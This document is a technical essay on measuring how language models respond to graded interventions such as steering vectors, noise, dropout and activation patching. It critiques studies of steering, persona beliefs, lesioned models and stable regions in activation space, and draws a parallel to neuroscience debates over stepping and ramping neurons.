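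In a real transformer the U cannot keep rising, because the model normalises its activations. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, so mainly its direction matters. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector has length 1, at right angles to it. At strength 10 the sum lies 45 degrees from the original activation, at strength 100 it lies 84 degrees away, and at strength 1,000 more than 89. Further steering hardly changes the direction. The later layers also read normalised activations, so the amount they add stays bounded. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt, so the loss levels off.

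This could explain where additivity breaks down in Bigelow and colleagues' data. At very large steering strengths, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. If the output no longer depends on the prompt, the model gives "Yes" the same probability for every statement. Since "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements, the average probability of the persona's answer is 50%, whatever the probability of "Yes" is. An average near 50% therefore does not show that the model has become uncertain about the persona.

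Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 language models with up to 8 billion parameters and on 12 concepts, including joy, evil and medicine. They consistently found the bumps, the U-shaped loss and its plateau. The concept's probability followed a sigmoid in most cases, but less reliably in early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. They measured this probability by having another language model judge whether each generated text expressed the concept. In one case the curve rose early, dipped and rose again because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil. Clearer instructions to the judge removed most of the early rise.

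### What additivity leaves open

A simple calculation shows how examples and steering can add in log-odds without a belief. Let h be the final activation for a question without examples or steering. Suppose that N examples add a vector u(N) to it, and that steering adds sv. If w is the difference between the output weights for "Yes" and "No", the log-odds of "Yes" are

w·(h + u(N) + sv) = w·h + w·u(N) + s(w·v)

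apart from the final normalisation. This equation has the same form as the belief model. Its first term acts as the prior constant b, the second as the evidence and the third as the effect of steering. Nothing in it requires the two inputs to affect a common internal variable.

The balanced questions rule out the simplest version of this account, in which steering adds a fixed amount to the logit of "Yes". That would help on half of the statements and hurt on the other half, so steering equally hard towards "No" would have about the same average effect. But positive and negative steering had opposite effects on the average, so later layers must combine the steering vector with the content of each statement.

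The effects of examples and steering could add without the model representing a belief about the persona. Examples might lead some attention heads to copy answers from similar earlier questions, while steering changes how other parts of the network process the statement. Each mechanism would favour "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others, and their contributions would still add in the final logit.

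Calling one contribution the prior and the other evidence doesn't distinguish the accounts either. Bayes' rule adds the two terms in the same way, so we could just as well describe steering as extra evidence. In the example with made-up values, a steering strength of 1 had the same effect at the crossover point as 11 examples.

Bigelow and colleagues' case for belief rests mainly on how much their model explains. The model covers two methods of control that researchers usually treat separately, and it predicts their combined effect with four constants. It also extends earlier work that successfully described learning from examples as Bayesian inference, including in small artificial tasks. They use the linear representation hypothesis to explain why steering should add a constant to the log-odds, instead of simply fitting one.

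These are good reasons to investigate the theory further, but each has a limit. The derivation assumes that different concepts have nearly perpendicular directions. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that a space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and use the resulting overlap to explain why steering affects some prompts differently from others. The classifier in the derivation is also a probe, so it could detect a concept that the model does not use as a belief. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model would carry out the inference, and why steering usually works in only one or a few layers.

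They also report that their equation fits averages better than it fits the raw data, and compare this to people, who may reason poorly as individuals but well in aggregate. These averages could also come from a mixture of questions that each switch abruptly at a different value of as + γN^(1−α), so adding a second input does not show whether individual questions switch abruptly or gradually.

Averaging over questions can also hide additivity. Suppose steering adds 3 to the log-odds on half of the questions and subtracts 1 on the rest. If every question starts at 50%, steering raises the average to 61%. If examples have already brought every question to 95%, the same steering lowers the average to 94%. A researcher looking only at the averages would see an interaction, even though the two inputs add in log-odds on every question. Researchers therefore need to test additivity on single questions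 as well as on the average.

A more direct test of the belief account would compare combinations of examples and steering that have the same effect. With the made-up values, 36 examples without steering, 25 examples at strength 1 and 16 at strength 2 all give 50%. If both inputs change one belief, the three combinations should also have equal effects on other behaviour that depends on the persona, such as the model's advice or stories. If examples mainly teach the model to copy answers, the model might show less of the persona in its stories with 36 examples than with the other combinations, even though its answers to "Yes" and "No" questions match. Equal effects across many unrelated behaviours would favour a shared variable, which additivity alone can't establish.

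Another test would keep the number of examples fixed and vary how strongly each one distinguishes the persona from its absence. In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, every example supported the target concept, so the amount of evidence changed only with the number of examples. Bayes' rule predicts that an answer narcissists and other people are equally likely to give will not change the log-odds, because p(x|c) and p(x|c′) are equal, and that answers contradicting the persona will lower them. If the log-odds followed these differences, and steering still added the same amount, we would have much better reason to describe the examples as evidence. If uninformative examples raised the log-odds just as much, the model would more likely be responding to the number or format of the examples.

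## Measuring internal quantities at every dose

Bigelow and colleagues explained steering as a change in belief, but they measured only the model's answers. A researcher who can read the activations can measure the effect of each dose at every layer and look for where the relationship between dose and effect changes from a straight line to a curve.

The researcher first does a clean run of each item at dose zero, then runs it at every other dose and records the quantities below, where h_ℓ(d) is the activation at layer ℓ and dose d, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

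| Quantity | Calculation | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Δ_ℓ(d) = h_ℓ(d) − h_ℓ(0) | The two runs may have different tokens at the same position |
| Relative size | ‖Δ_ℓ(d)‖ / ‖h_ℓ(0)‖ | Later layers may ignore a large displacement |
| Projection on a direction w | w·Δ_ℓ(d) | Another direction may give another shape |
| Probe reading | Score from a probe trained on other data | A probability has already passed through a sigmoid |
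| Answer margin | Logit of one answer minus logit of its rival | The strongest rival may change with the dose |
| Output entropy | −Σ_v p(v) log p(v) | Very different distributions can have equal entropy |

The next step is to plot each quantity against dose, for each item separately, in the order the model computes them. If the projection rises in a straight line at every layer up to 20, but from layer 21 onwards it stays flat, jumps and stays flat again, the search for a switch narrows to layer 21. If even the margin rises in a straight line and only the probability of the answer is S-shaped, the softmax produced the S-shape.

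The clean and disturbed runs must process the same text. Once the disturbed model writes a different word, its later activations differ partly because that word is now in its input. For this reason, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, recorded a damaged model's output probabilities before it wrote its first token.

The direction w must come from separate data. With ten doses above zero and activations of several thousand numbers, a researcher can nearly always find a direction along which one item's displacement follows any chosen curve exactly. This requires only that none of the ten displacements is a weighted sum of the others. A researcher who searched for the direction with the sharpest jump would therefore find a sharp jump whatever the model was doing.

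### The slope as a product of gains

Let z_i(d) be an internal quantity for item i, m_i the margin that results from it, and g the scoring rule. The chain rule gives the slope of the aggregate curve:

dR/dd = (1/N) Σ_i g′(m_i) · (dm_i/dz_i) · (dz_i/dd)

Each factor is the gain of one stage. From right to left, the gains are the change in z per unit of dose, the change in the margin per unit of z, and the change in the score per logit of margin. More layers add more factors. If the score is the probability p of one of two answers, the last gain is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The response can therefore become about 25 times less steep while both internal gains stay constant. An arg-max score has a slope of zero everywhere except where the answer flips, so the margin is more useful to plot.

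The researcher has to multiply the two gains for each item before averaging across items. Suppose that on half of the items, each unit of dose raises z by 2, but z has no effect on the margin. On the other half, the dose has no effect on z, although each unit of z would raise the margin by 2. Both gains average 1, so the product of the averages is 1, even though the dose doesn't change the margin on any item.

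The formula also assumes that the whole effect passes through z. In a transformer, part of a disturbance can bypass any one component through the residual stream. The ratio of the change in the margin to the change in z then includes the effect of that other route. Only changing z directly can show whether z moves the margin.

### The scale of an internal quantity

Two made-up models show what recording z can add. Let sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In model A, z = d and the response is sigmoid(2(z − 3)). In model B, z = sigmoid(2(d − 3)) and the response is z.

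| Dose | Response in both | z in A | z in B | Gains in A (dose to z, z to response) | Gains in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.12 | 1 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.88 | 1 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 1 |

No amount of response data would separate the models, but a few readings of z do. For a response r = g(z(d)), the curvature has two parts:

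r″ = g″(z)·(z′)² + g′(z)·z″

The first part is the bend that the later stage adds, and the second is the bend already present in z. In model A the second part is zero, and in model B the first part is zero.

The separation between models A and B disappears if the researcher is free to rescale z. Suppose someone studying model A records y = sigmoid(2(z − 3)) instead of z. The readings are then 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, and the response equals y, so model A now matches model B. Because z and y contain the same information, the sweep doesn't determine which is correct to plot. To claim that the bend lies before or after z, the researcher therefore needs to fix the scale using something other than the curve.

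Layers add vectors to the residual stream, so a projection on a fixed direction has a natural scale. The unit and zero point are arbitrary, but changing them cannot make a straight line curve. A probe's raw score also has such a scale, though the probability computed from it does not. But each layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, so a projection that rises in a straight line may be curved by the time the next layer uses it. It therefore helps to plot the projection both before and after normalisation.

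A second input can also determine which scale to use. If its effect and the dose's effect add in z, they generally will not add in y, just as effects that add in log-odds generally do not add in percentages. If there is independent reason to think that the two inputs act separately on one quantity, the scale on which their effects add is the better choice.

If doses affect the response only through z, two conditions that give an item the same z should also give it the same response, even if one used weak noise in an early layer and the other used strong noise in a late layer. This prediction holds on any scale because equal values of z stay equal after rescaling, so rescaling cannot account for a difference between the two responses.

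### Corrupted text at three levels

Chan and colleagues measured outputs, hidden activations and attention heads in the same experiments. They corrupted 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways, including replacing characters, replacing tokens and shuffling a stretch of tokens, at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%. They compared outputs in four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, but looked at attention heads only in the smallest GPT-2.

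The table below shows the results of replacing tokens at random in that model's input. Output divergence is the edit distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the texts the model generates from clean and corrupted input. The two columns of increases give the average rise from the previous replacement rate, per additional percentage point of tokens replaced.

| Tokens replaced | Output divergence | Increase per point | Negative log-likelihood | Increase per point |
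|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 3.92 | – |
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.036 | 4.81 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.016 | 8.57 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.005 | 10.24 | 0.08 |

Output divergence flattens much more than negative log-likelihood does. Because output divergence cannot exceed 1 and depends on which tokens the model writes, its flattening is weak evidence that the internal disturbance has levelled off.

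The researchers compared activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among token positions in two runs and equals 1 if the patterns match. Similarity to the clean run generally fell as corruption increased, most for changed characters and typing errors and least for shuffling. But changing characters also changes how the text splits into tokens. The fortieth token in the corrupted text may belong to a different word from the fortieth in the clean text, so these CKA values reflect both changes in the model's processing and mismatched positions. Replacing and shuffling tokens avoids this problem because the number of tokens stays the same.

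CKA can also completely miss a disturbance that the displacement would show. The calculation first subtracts the average activation over positions, so adding the same steering vector at every position would leave CKA at exactly 1 in that layer, however strong the steering was.

Intrinsic dimension, another measure, estimates the number of independent directions in which neighbouring activations vary. At the higher corruption rates, changed characters and typing errors lowered it in early layers, whereas random token replacement raised it more than any other corruption did. This suggests that the corruptions differ in their internal effects and not just in strength, although the change in tokens may explain part of the contrast.

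The study also shows that the same replacement rate can affect a model's internal quantities by different amounts. The researchers replaced up to 30% of tokens with ones chosen to make the text as improbable as possible, and compared this with random replacements at the same positions. The chosen tokens raised the smallest GPT-2's negative log-likelihood to 11.0, while the random ones raised it to 8.5. CKA was also lower for the chosen tokens. The experiment tested only three rates above zero, which is too few to show at which layer a bend first appears.

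### Comparing dropout with noise

The disturbances that Fornasiere and colleagues used raise the same problem of unequal doses. They changed the output of every attention and MLP part while a model read one sentence. Dropout at rate p sets each number x in the output to zero with probability p, and otherwise replaces it with x/(1 − p). The average stays at x, and the variance is x²p/(1 − p). The typical displacement, as a share of the output's own length, is therefore

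√(p/(1 − p))

which is 0.5 at a rate of 20% and 1 at a rate of 50%. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds a displacement of the same typical length whether the output is large or small.

The researchers set each model's upper limit at the strongest disturbance under which it still answered simple questions with at least 95% accuracy. For noise, this was σ = 0.004 in Mistral-Small-24B and 0.27 in Seed-OSS-36B, a 67-fold difference. For dropout, the limits were rates of 52% and 86%, which correspond to relative displacements of 1.0 and 2.5. This suggests that Seed-OSS tolerates somewhat more disturbance, but most of the 67-fold difference probably reflects a difference in the size of the two models' activations. Dividing the noise by activation size would give a fairer dose for comparing models.

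Results from Olmo3.1-32B, one of the eight models, show why the margin is worth recording alongside the answer. The model could identify with high accuracy which of two sentences was disturbed, but it rarely answered "Yes" when shown one sentence and asked whether anything had disturbed it. The researchers compared versions from different stages of training and found that one stage, in which the model learned from pairs of answers marked as better and worse, had made it less likely to say "Yes" when uncertain, but no less sensitive to the disturbance.

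A shift in the starting point can keep noise from changing a model's answer. If noise raises the margin of "Yes" over "No" from −2 to 2 logits, the answer flips. If it raises the margin from −8 to −4, the model answers "No" at every dose, although the noise moves the margin by the same 4 logits. A plot of the margin at each dose would show this increase even though the answers stay the same.

A probe would be less helpful here. The researchers expect that a simple one could easily distinguish dropout from noise, because the two leave different traces in the activations. They cannot explain how some models connect those traces to the words "dropout" and "noise". A probe placed where the disturbance enters would probably give a clean rising curve even in Llama3.1-8B, which stayed near chance at this task when given labelled examples. Finding the first layer where that model's readings differ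 from those of a successful model would be more informative.

### Damage to a model that names pictures

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues studied LLaVA 1.6, which combines an image encoder with a 40-layer language model. In one layer at a time, they multiplied the weights associated with 10% to 100% of the units by random factors. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level, with 50 random seeds for each, and collected about 37 million attempts to name a picture.

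An earlier study with the same kind of damage, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), looked only at the answers. It searched for settings that would reproduce the errors of 278 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. For 79.5% of these people, it found a setting that matched the person's mix of answers in all seven categories, within the variation expected on a retest. Even a match this close can't locate the damage, because different combinations of layer and noise may produce the same mix.

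The later study by Yang and colleagues also examined the token probabilities behind each answer. One measure was spectral flatness, the geometric mean of the probabilities divided by their ordinary mean. It equals 1 if all the probabilities are equal and approaches 0 if one token dominates. Spectral flatness averaged 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for semantic errors such as "dog" for a cat, 0.70 when the model failed to name the picture and 0.83 for invented words.

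The researchers plotted four measures of these probabilities against the noise level:

- Flatness rose as a sigmoid.
- The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution fell steadily.
- The participation ratio, which is roughly the number of tokens sharing the probability, rose in a straight line.
- A contrast ratio, which measures how far the winning token stands out, fell exponentially.

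All four measures summarise the same probabilities, so the curve's shape depends on which measure the researcher plots. The researchers standardised the measures before combining them because the contrast ratio varied over a much larger range than the others. Standardising subtracts one constant from each measure and divides by another, which makes the scales comparable without changing the shape of any curve. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the measures cover the full vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, as the main text describes, or the ten most probable tokens, as the supplement describes. This difference could change the values and even the shapes of the curves.

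Yang and colleagues conclude from the smooth curves that the damage has no sudden effects. But the curves average over many pictures and 50 seeds, so an abrupt collapse could still occur on each picture.

Another of their analyses is more informative because it resembles the scale-free test described above. Damaging the first few layers left about 25% of answers correct, whereas damaging the last layer left about 80%. But when the researchers grouped the conditions by flatness, the same sequence of errors appeared for early, middle and late layers. As flatness rose, correct answers were replaced by semantic errors, and then by invented words and failures to answer. The layer mainly determined how flat the probabilities became, not which errors occurred at a given flatness.

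This is reasonable evidence that flatness summarises the severity of the damage. It would be stronger if the proportions of errors matched at each level of flatness, not just their order. But flatness describes the last stage before the answer, so many different kinds of internal damage could pass this test.

### Steering curves that a probe did not predict

Steering lets the researcher precisely control the first displacement, but this may reveal little about the resulting behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B while it worked as an agent with tools such as web search. He trained a probe for each trait on sparse features of the activations and converted the probe's weights into a steering vector. Each condition covered 50 scenarios.

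Yap reports three shapes of curve. Steering towards autonomy or deference made the model act on its own more often until the output collapsed at high strength. Steering towards tool use gave what he calls a phase transition. Steering towards persistence or risk-taking made the model ask the user fewer questions but did not make it act more.

The phase transition depends on the measure. The table shows the results for the tool-use vector. A proactive call is any use of a tool other than asking the user. Cohen's d is the difference from the unsteered average divided by the standard deviation.

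| Steering strength | Proactive calls per scenario | Cohen's d | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | – | 38% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 52% |
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.63 | 58% |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.39 | 26% |

The number of calls more than doubles at every step and forms a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis. Cohen's d rises and then falls, because the scenarios differ much more from one another at strength 3. Only the last column suggests that the model became less active before it became more active, and the increase from 38% to 58% is a difference of ten scenarios.

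The comparison between tool use and risk-taking is harder to dismiss because the two vectors are closely matched. Both act at layer 21 and have similar lengths (23.8 and 22.5), so the two displacements were nearly the same size at any given strength. Their probes explained 79.2% and 79.5% of the variance in the labels on new prompts. But only the tool-use vector made the model act substantially more, so probe accuracy and displacement size at the steered layer did not predict the behaviour.

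The contrast may be smaller than it appears. Yap says that the risk vector never increased proactive calls, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.00, but another of his tables gives 0.26 for the same measure at strength 2. That value is not statistically significant, and all the results come from one model. Recording the displacement at layers 22 to 39 would show whether the risk vector's effect fades before the output or reaches it without favouring any action.

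In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) recorded how steering at one layer affected later layers. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers numbered from 0 to 11. Each prompt contained a user's message and two possible replies, a supportive one labelled A and an unsupportive one labelled B, and ended with "I choose (". They added a steering vector at one layer, varying its strength in many small steps. At later layers they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation, as if the model had stopped there.

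When they steered at layer 0, the margin of A over B rose steeply with strength at layer 1 but only slightly at layer 11. They conclude that the model encodes reassurance early and then dilutes it. Normalisation could produce the same pattern. Suppose the steering contributes a vector of length 5 at every layer, while the residual stream grows from length 10 at layer 1 to length 100 at layer 11. Scaling both activations to a standard size then makes the contribution ten times smaller at layer 11 than at layer 1, although no layer has removed it. Plotting the unnormalised projection as well would distinguish the two explanations.

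The steering vector may also represent something simpler than reassurance. The researchers built it from the difference between prompts that ended by choosing A and otherwise identical prompts that ended by choosing B. Since A was always the supportive reply, the vector could just favour the letter A. The controls, a random vector and one at right angles to the steering vector, had almost no effect. This shows that the direction matters, but it doesn't rule out a preference for the letter. The random vector also had length one, so unless the steering vector did too, the same strength produced displacements of different sizes. Swapping the order of the replies in half of the prompts would test whether the vector favours the supportive reply or the letter.

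Ismail and colleagues also look for tipping points, where the preferred answer changes. With steering at layer 3, the supportive answer overtook the other at a strength of about zero, which means only that the unsteered model was close to a tie. A margin that rises in a straight line will also cross zero somewhere, so a crossing is not evidence that the curve bends.

### Steps and ramps in parietal neurons

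Neuroscientists have argued for a decade over whether an internal measurement shows a gradual process or an average of sudden ones. In the usual experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction with an eye movement. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* describes how the firing rate of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) ramps up before an eye movement towards the part of the visual field those neurons respond to. The ramp is steeper when more of the dots move in the same direction. Researchers interpreted the ramp as the gradual accumulation of evidence.

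These ramps were averages over many trials. In 2015, Latimer and colleagues argued that on single trials many LIP neurons jump from one firing rate to another. If the jump comes at a different time on each trial, the average is still a ramp. This is the same mixture problem, with time as the dose and trials as the items.

Single trials were difficult to classify because spikes are noisy. A neuron that fires 40 times a second produces two spikes in 50 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 if the spikes are random. A step and a ramp look much the same in such data. According to *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, other researchers have suggested that the way trials are sampled can reverse the classification, even in artificial data where the correct answer is known. The paper's own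 analysis of dopamine signals from a different task classified about half of the trials as steps and half as ramps.

Other evidence in that paper supported ramps, including a test that varies a threshold on the signal. A step crosses a low and a high threshold at the same moment, whereas a ramp crosses the low one earlier. The time between the crossing and the animal's movement should therefore depend on the threshold only if the signal ramps. This test is more useful than comparing how well the two accounts fit, because they predict different results.

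Recording many neurons at once reduces the noise. A hundred neurons, each with an underlying rate of 40 spikes per second, would produce 200 spikes on average in 50 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 14 if their noise is independent, so the experimenter could follow the signal on a single trial. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) explains that this was hard in LIP because neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field are scattered, so older electrodes could not record many of them together.

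*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports recordings, made with newer probes, of 54 to 203 LIP neurons per session, together with 13 to 36 neurons in the superior colliculus, which receives signals from LIP. Averaged over trials, activity in the two areas looked similar, apart from a large burst in the colliculus just before the eye movement. Averaging hid a difference in their dynamics that was visible on single trials.

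Averaging over neurons can create a ramp too. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* notes that the population can ramp even when individual neurons step. On every trial, the average will jump if all the neurons step together, but if they step at different times it will ramp, just as it would if each neuron ramped. Recordings from many neurons can therefore rule out a shared step more easily than staggered steps.

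Single-trial models also need to predict data the researcher did not use to fit them. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) compares how well its model and the trial-averaged firing rate predict a neuron's spike times in separate trials. The average has an advantage because it uses the animal's actual choice on each trial. A model that still predicted the spikes better would show that single trials have structure the average lacks.

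The choice of direction matters in these experiments as well. In the standard task, one eye movement reports both that the monkey has finished deciding and what it has decided. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to report the two separately and found distinct but coordinated representations in LIP (*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*). A projection that tracks "the decision" in one task may therefore combine two quantities that another task would separate.

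Researchers can read every activation in a language model exactly on every run, so they don't need to average out recording noise. But they recreate the neuroscientists' problem if they average over items, seeds or token positions before plotting.

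## Changing the internal state directly

A quantity can track the answer at every dose without affecting it. Noise added to an early layer usually increases the displacement in later layers too, and may also raise the output entropy, the length of the activations and the readings of many probes. If the answer changes over the same doses, all of these quantities will predict the change, but most may be by-products of whatever caused it. To find out which ones affect the answer, the researcher has to change them directly.

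### Holding and setting a quantity

Let z be the quantity being tested, such as the output of one attention head. In a hold test, the researcher applies the dose but overwrites z with the value it had on the same item at dose zero. If the response shrinks, part of the effect depended on the change in z. In a set test, the researcher leaves the dose at zero and overwrites z with its high-dose value. If the response appears, the change in z is enough to produce it. Both are forms of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another.

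Suppose a model answers 5% of items wrongly at dose zero and 85% at a high dose. Four simple mechanisms give different pairs of results:

| How the dose acts | Errors with z held | Errors with z set |
|---|---|---|
| Only through z | 5% | 85% |
| Through another route, with z as a by-product | 85% | 5% |
| Through z and another route, either of which is enough | 85% | 85% |
| Through z and another route, both of which are necessary | 5% | 5% |

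A researcher who ran only the hold test would mistake the third mechanism for the second, and one who ran only the set test would mistake the fourth for the second.

Real results usually fall between these extremes. If 25% of answers are wrong with z held, the calculation is

total effect = 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80

effect that remains = 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20

share that passes through z = (0.80 − 0.20)/0.80 = 75%

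The 75% figure assumes that the edit changes only z and what z itself affects, and that the other routes carry the same effect whether or not the researcher holds z fixed. It is also an average, so z might carry the whole effect on three quarters of the affected items and none of it on the rest.

The share of the effect that passes through z also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the error rate rises from −2.94 to 1.73, and holding z brings it down to −1.10, so about 61% of the effect passes through z. If the two routes add in log-odds, setting z at dose zero would raise the error rate only to 47%, which is 53% of the total effect in percentage points. The hold test and the set test would therefore give 75% and 53% for the same mechanism, even if both were done correctly.

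A researcher can also get a large share simply by editing too much of the model's state. If the dose acts before layer 20 and the researcher restores the entire residual stream after layer 20, at every token position, the response must return to 5%, because all later layers receive clean input. The result is informative only when z is a small part of the state.

Setting z can also help locate the source of a bend in the response curve. The researcher copies the value that z had at each dose into a run at dose zero and plots the response. If z rose in a straight line with the dose but the response to the copied values jumps, the threshold lies after z in the computation.

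### Repairing answers to rewritten questions

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with quantities that track failure and then intervened on them. They used 500 MMLU questions and six families of rewrites, such as adding irrelevant facts or rearranging the grammar. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but failed on 193 of their 2,394 rewrites.

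They predicted these failures from three numbers: the margin on the original question, the displacement that the rewrite caused at layer 52, and the gain, which is the displacement at layer 54 divided by that at layer 52. They tested the predictor on a family of rewrites and a set of questions that it had not been fitted to. Its average AUROC was 0.953, compared with 0.869 for the margin alone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. In Gemma 4 31B, the predictor scored 0.910 and the margin alone scored 0.787.

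These results suggested that an answer fails when the model shrinks a displacement too little relative to the margin. But Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same MMLU data, which probably inflates the scores. When they applied the Qwen predictor unchanged to ReClor, a set of logical reading questions, it scored 0.926, while the margin alone scored 0.956, although only 15 rewrites failed there. Comparing failed and successful rewrites of the same question gives more convincing evidence, because the original margin is identical. The failed rewrite had the higher gain in 78% of these pairs.

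In graded hold tests on 187 failed rewrites, Hu and colleagues moved the final token's state at layer 54 part of the way back to its value on the original question.

| Displacement removed | Average rise in the right answer's margin | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.11 | 18% |
| 50% | 2.27 | 51% |
| 75% | 3.48 | 69% |
| 100% | 4.79 | 81% |

Each step raises the average margin by 1.1 to 1.3 logits, while the share of repaired answers rises by 18, 34, 18 and 12 points. We would expect this pattern if the margins rose nearly steadily but started at different distances below zero. The averages could still hide jumps on single questions. Even full restoration left 19% of failures unrepaired, because the states at other token positions still came from the rewrite.

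Further tests showed that the size of the displacement is not enough to determine whether a rewrite fails. For 44 questions with both failed and successful rewrites, Hu and colleagues isolated the part of the displacement that layers 53 and 54 had added at right angles to the incoming displacement. They replaced its direction with that from a rewrite with the opposite outcome, keeping the incoming displacement and the gain the same. This repaired 75% of the failed rewrites, compared with about 39% for matched random directions, and made 34% of the successful rewrites fail, compared with about 1%. The three numbers in the predictor therefore omit something that affects the answer.

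Hu and colleagues then looked for a smaller part of the model that carries the effect. They restored the output of a single attention or MLP part at the final token, and first averaged the results over all rewrites. This showed no clear benefit in any of three families, although the restoration reduced the later displacement by about 10%. When they went back to their earlier data, they found that restoring the layer-54 attention output helped when a rewrite had lowered the margin and hurt when the rewrite had raised it, so the effects cancelled out in the average.

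They therefore fixed a new rule, aimed only at failures, and tested it on 250 new ReClor questions. Restoring the layer-54 attention output repaired 13 of 27 failures. They also tried four random changes of the same size on each failure, and none of these 108 attempts repaired one.

This is good evidence that the attention output carries part of what makes some rewrites fail. But the comparison with random directions is a weak test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. The edit could also have worked by pushing the model towards the right answer's letter. To check this, Hu and colleagues changed the order of the options and borrowed corrections from other questions with the same correct letter. The question's own correction repaired 16 of 37 failures, while borrowed corrections succeeded in 10 of 148 attempts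 and random ones in none of 148. A general push towards a letter therefore explains little of the effect.

In the same experiment, 32 rewrites failed in at least one order, but 28 of them failed in only one, and none failed in all four. The researchers also had to compute a new correction for each order from the original question. They found no universal failure direction. They now claim only that margin, displacement and gain are useful common measurements, and that the direction that causes a failure depends on the question and its layout. The sample is small, with no more than 11 failures in any family of the new ReClor test, and the researchers had set 20 as the minimum for firm interpretation.

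A related set test shows why such percentages need care. Copying the rewrite's final-token state at layer 54 into a run on the original question changed the margin by an average of 0.90 logits, ignoring sign. The full rewrite changed it by 1.15, which gives a ratio of 79%. But the two effects differed by 0.39 logits on a typical pair, so the copied state often gave a noticeably different result from the rewrite. Hu and colleagues warn against reading such ratios as the share of an effect that passes through one place.

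### Moving activations along a path

An experimenter can also move an activation in small steps, instead of holding or setting z at one value, and observe how the rest of the network responds. Janiak and colleagues did this in 2024, in the experiment described at the start. Between prompts with different continuations, the output stayed flat, jumped, and stayed flat again. They call the flat parts stable regions.

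They also studied how these regions develop by blending the activations of 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts after the first layer, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, the output moved almost in a straight line. The jump became steeper with training and was steeper in larger models. The researchers took the median of each pair's steepest slope, so the trend cannot come merely from the jumps of different pairs moving closer together. In a plane through three activations, outputs varied smoothly early in training but later formed separate flat areas with sharp borders.

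These experiments are evidence for a threshold inside the network because the experimenter moves the activation evenly and the later layers respond unevenly. Comparisons with untrained models and near-synonymous prompts show that the method doesn't automatically produce a jump.

The choice of output measure could still create a similar pattern. If the logit difference between two answers fell in a straight line from 10 to −10, the softmax alone would concentrate most of the change in probability in one fifth of the path. Janiak and colleagues avoided this by measuring distance before the softmax, and saw a similar jump in the logit difference for the prompts they examined individually. The Kullback-Leibler divergence can also make the start of the curve look flat, because it grows with the square of the change when the change is small.

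Two other sources of sharpness remain even before the softmax:

- **Normalisation.** A straight path between two activations of equal length passes closer to zero in the middle. If they are at right angles, the direction changes twice as fast halfway along as at either end. This gives a mild S after normalisation, but not a long plateau and a jump.
- **Distance from one starting point.** An output that moves sideways while staying equally far from the start will appear to have stopped. The flat end of the curve could therefore hide some movement.

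In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations instead of blending them, which kept their length the same. They did this at layer 2 and measured the response at the second-to-last layer in six models. Small rotations had little effect, and the main results also held with other distance measures or the output probabilities. They defined the edge of a plateau as the angle at which the median response over 30 prompts passes a chosen level, normally half of the smaller maximum for the two directions being compared. This angle is therefore partly a convention, and a smooth curve with no special point would also pass half of its maximum somewhere.

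They compared directions for concepts such as gender and wealth with equal mixtures of two such directions. In their fitted curves, the mixtures typically needed a disturbance about 5% larger to reach the edge, while mixtures of random directions needed no increase. If only the size of a disturbance mattered, mixing two equally sensitive directions would not move the edge. This small but repeated difference suggests that later layers suppress some disturbances more than others, rather than simply ignoring all small ones.

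In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the state a few layers later moved per degree. This measure avoids both the softmax and the problem of distance from one starting point. The later state moved slowly around activations from real text, in areas they call basins. Between two such activations there was usually a barrier where it moved much faster.

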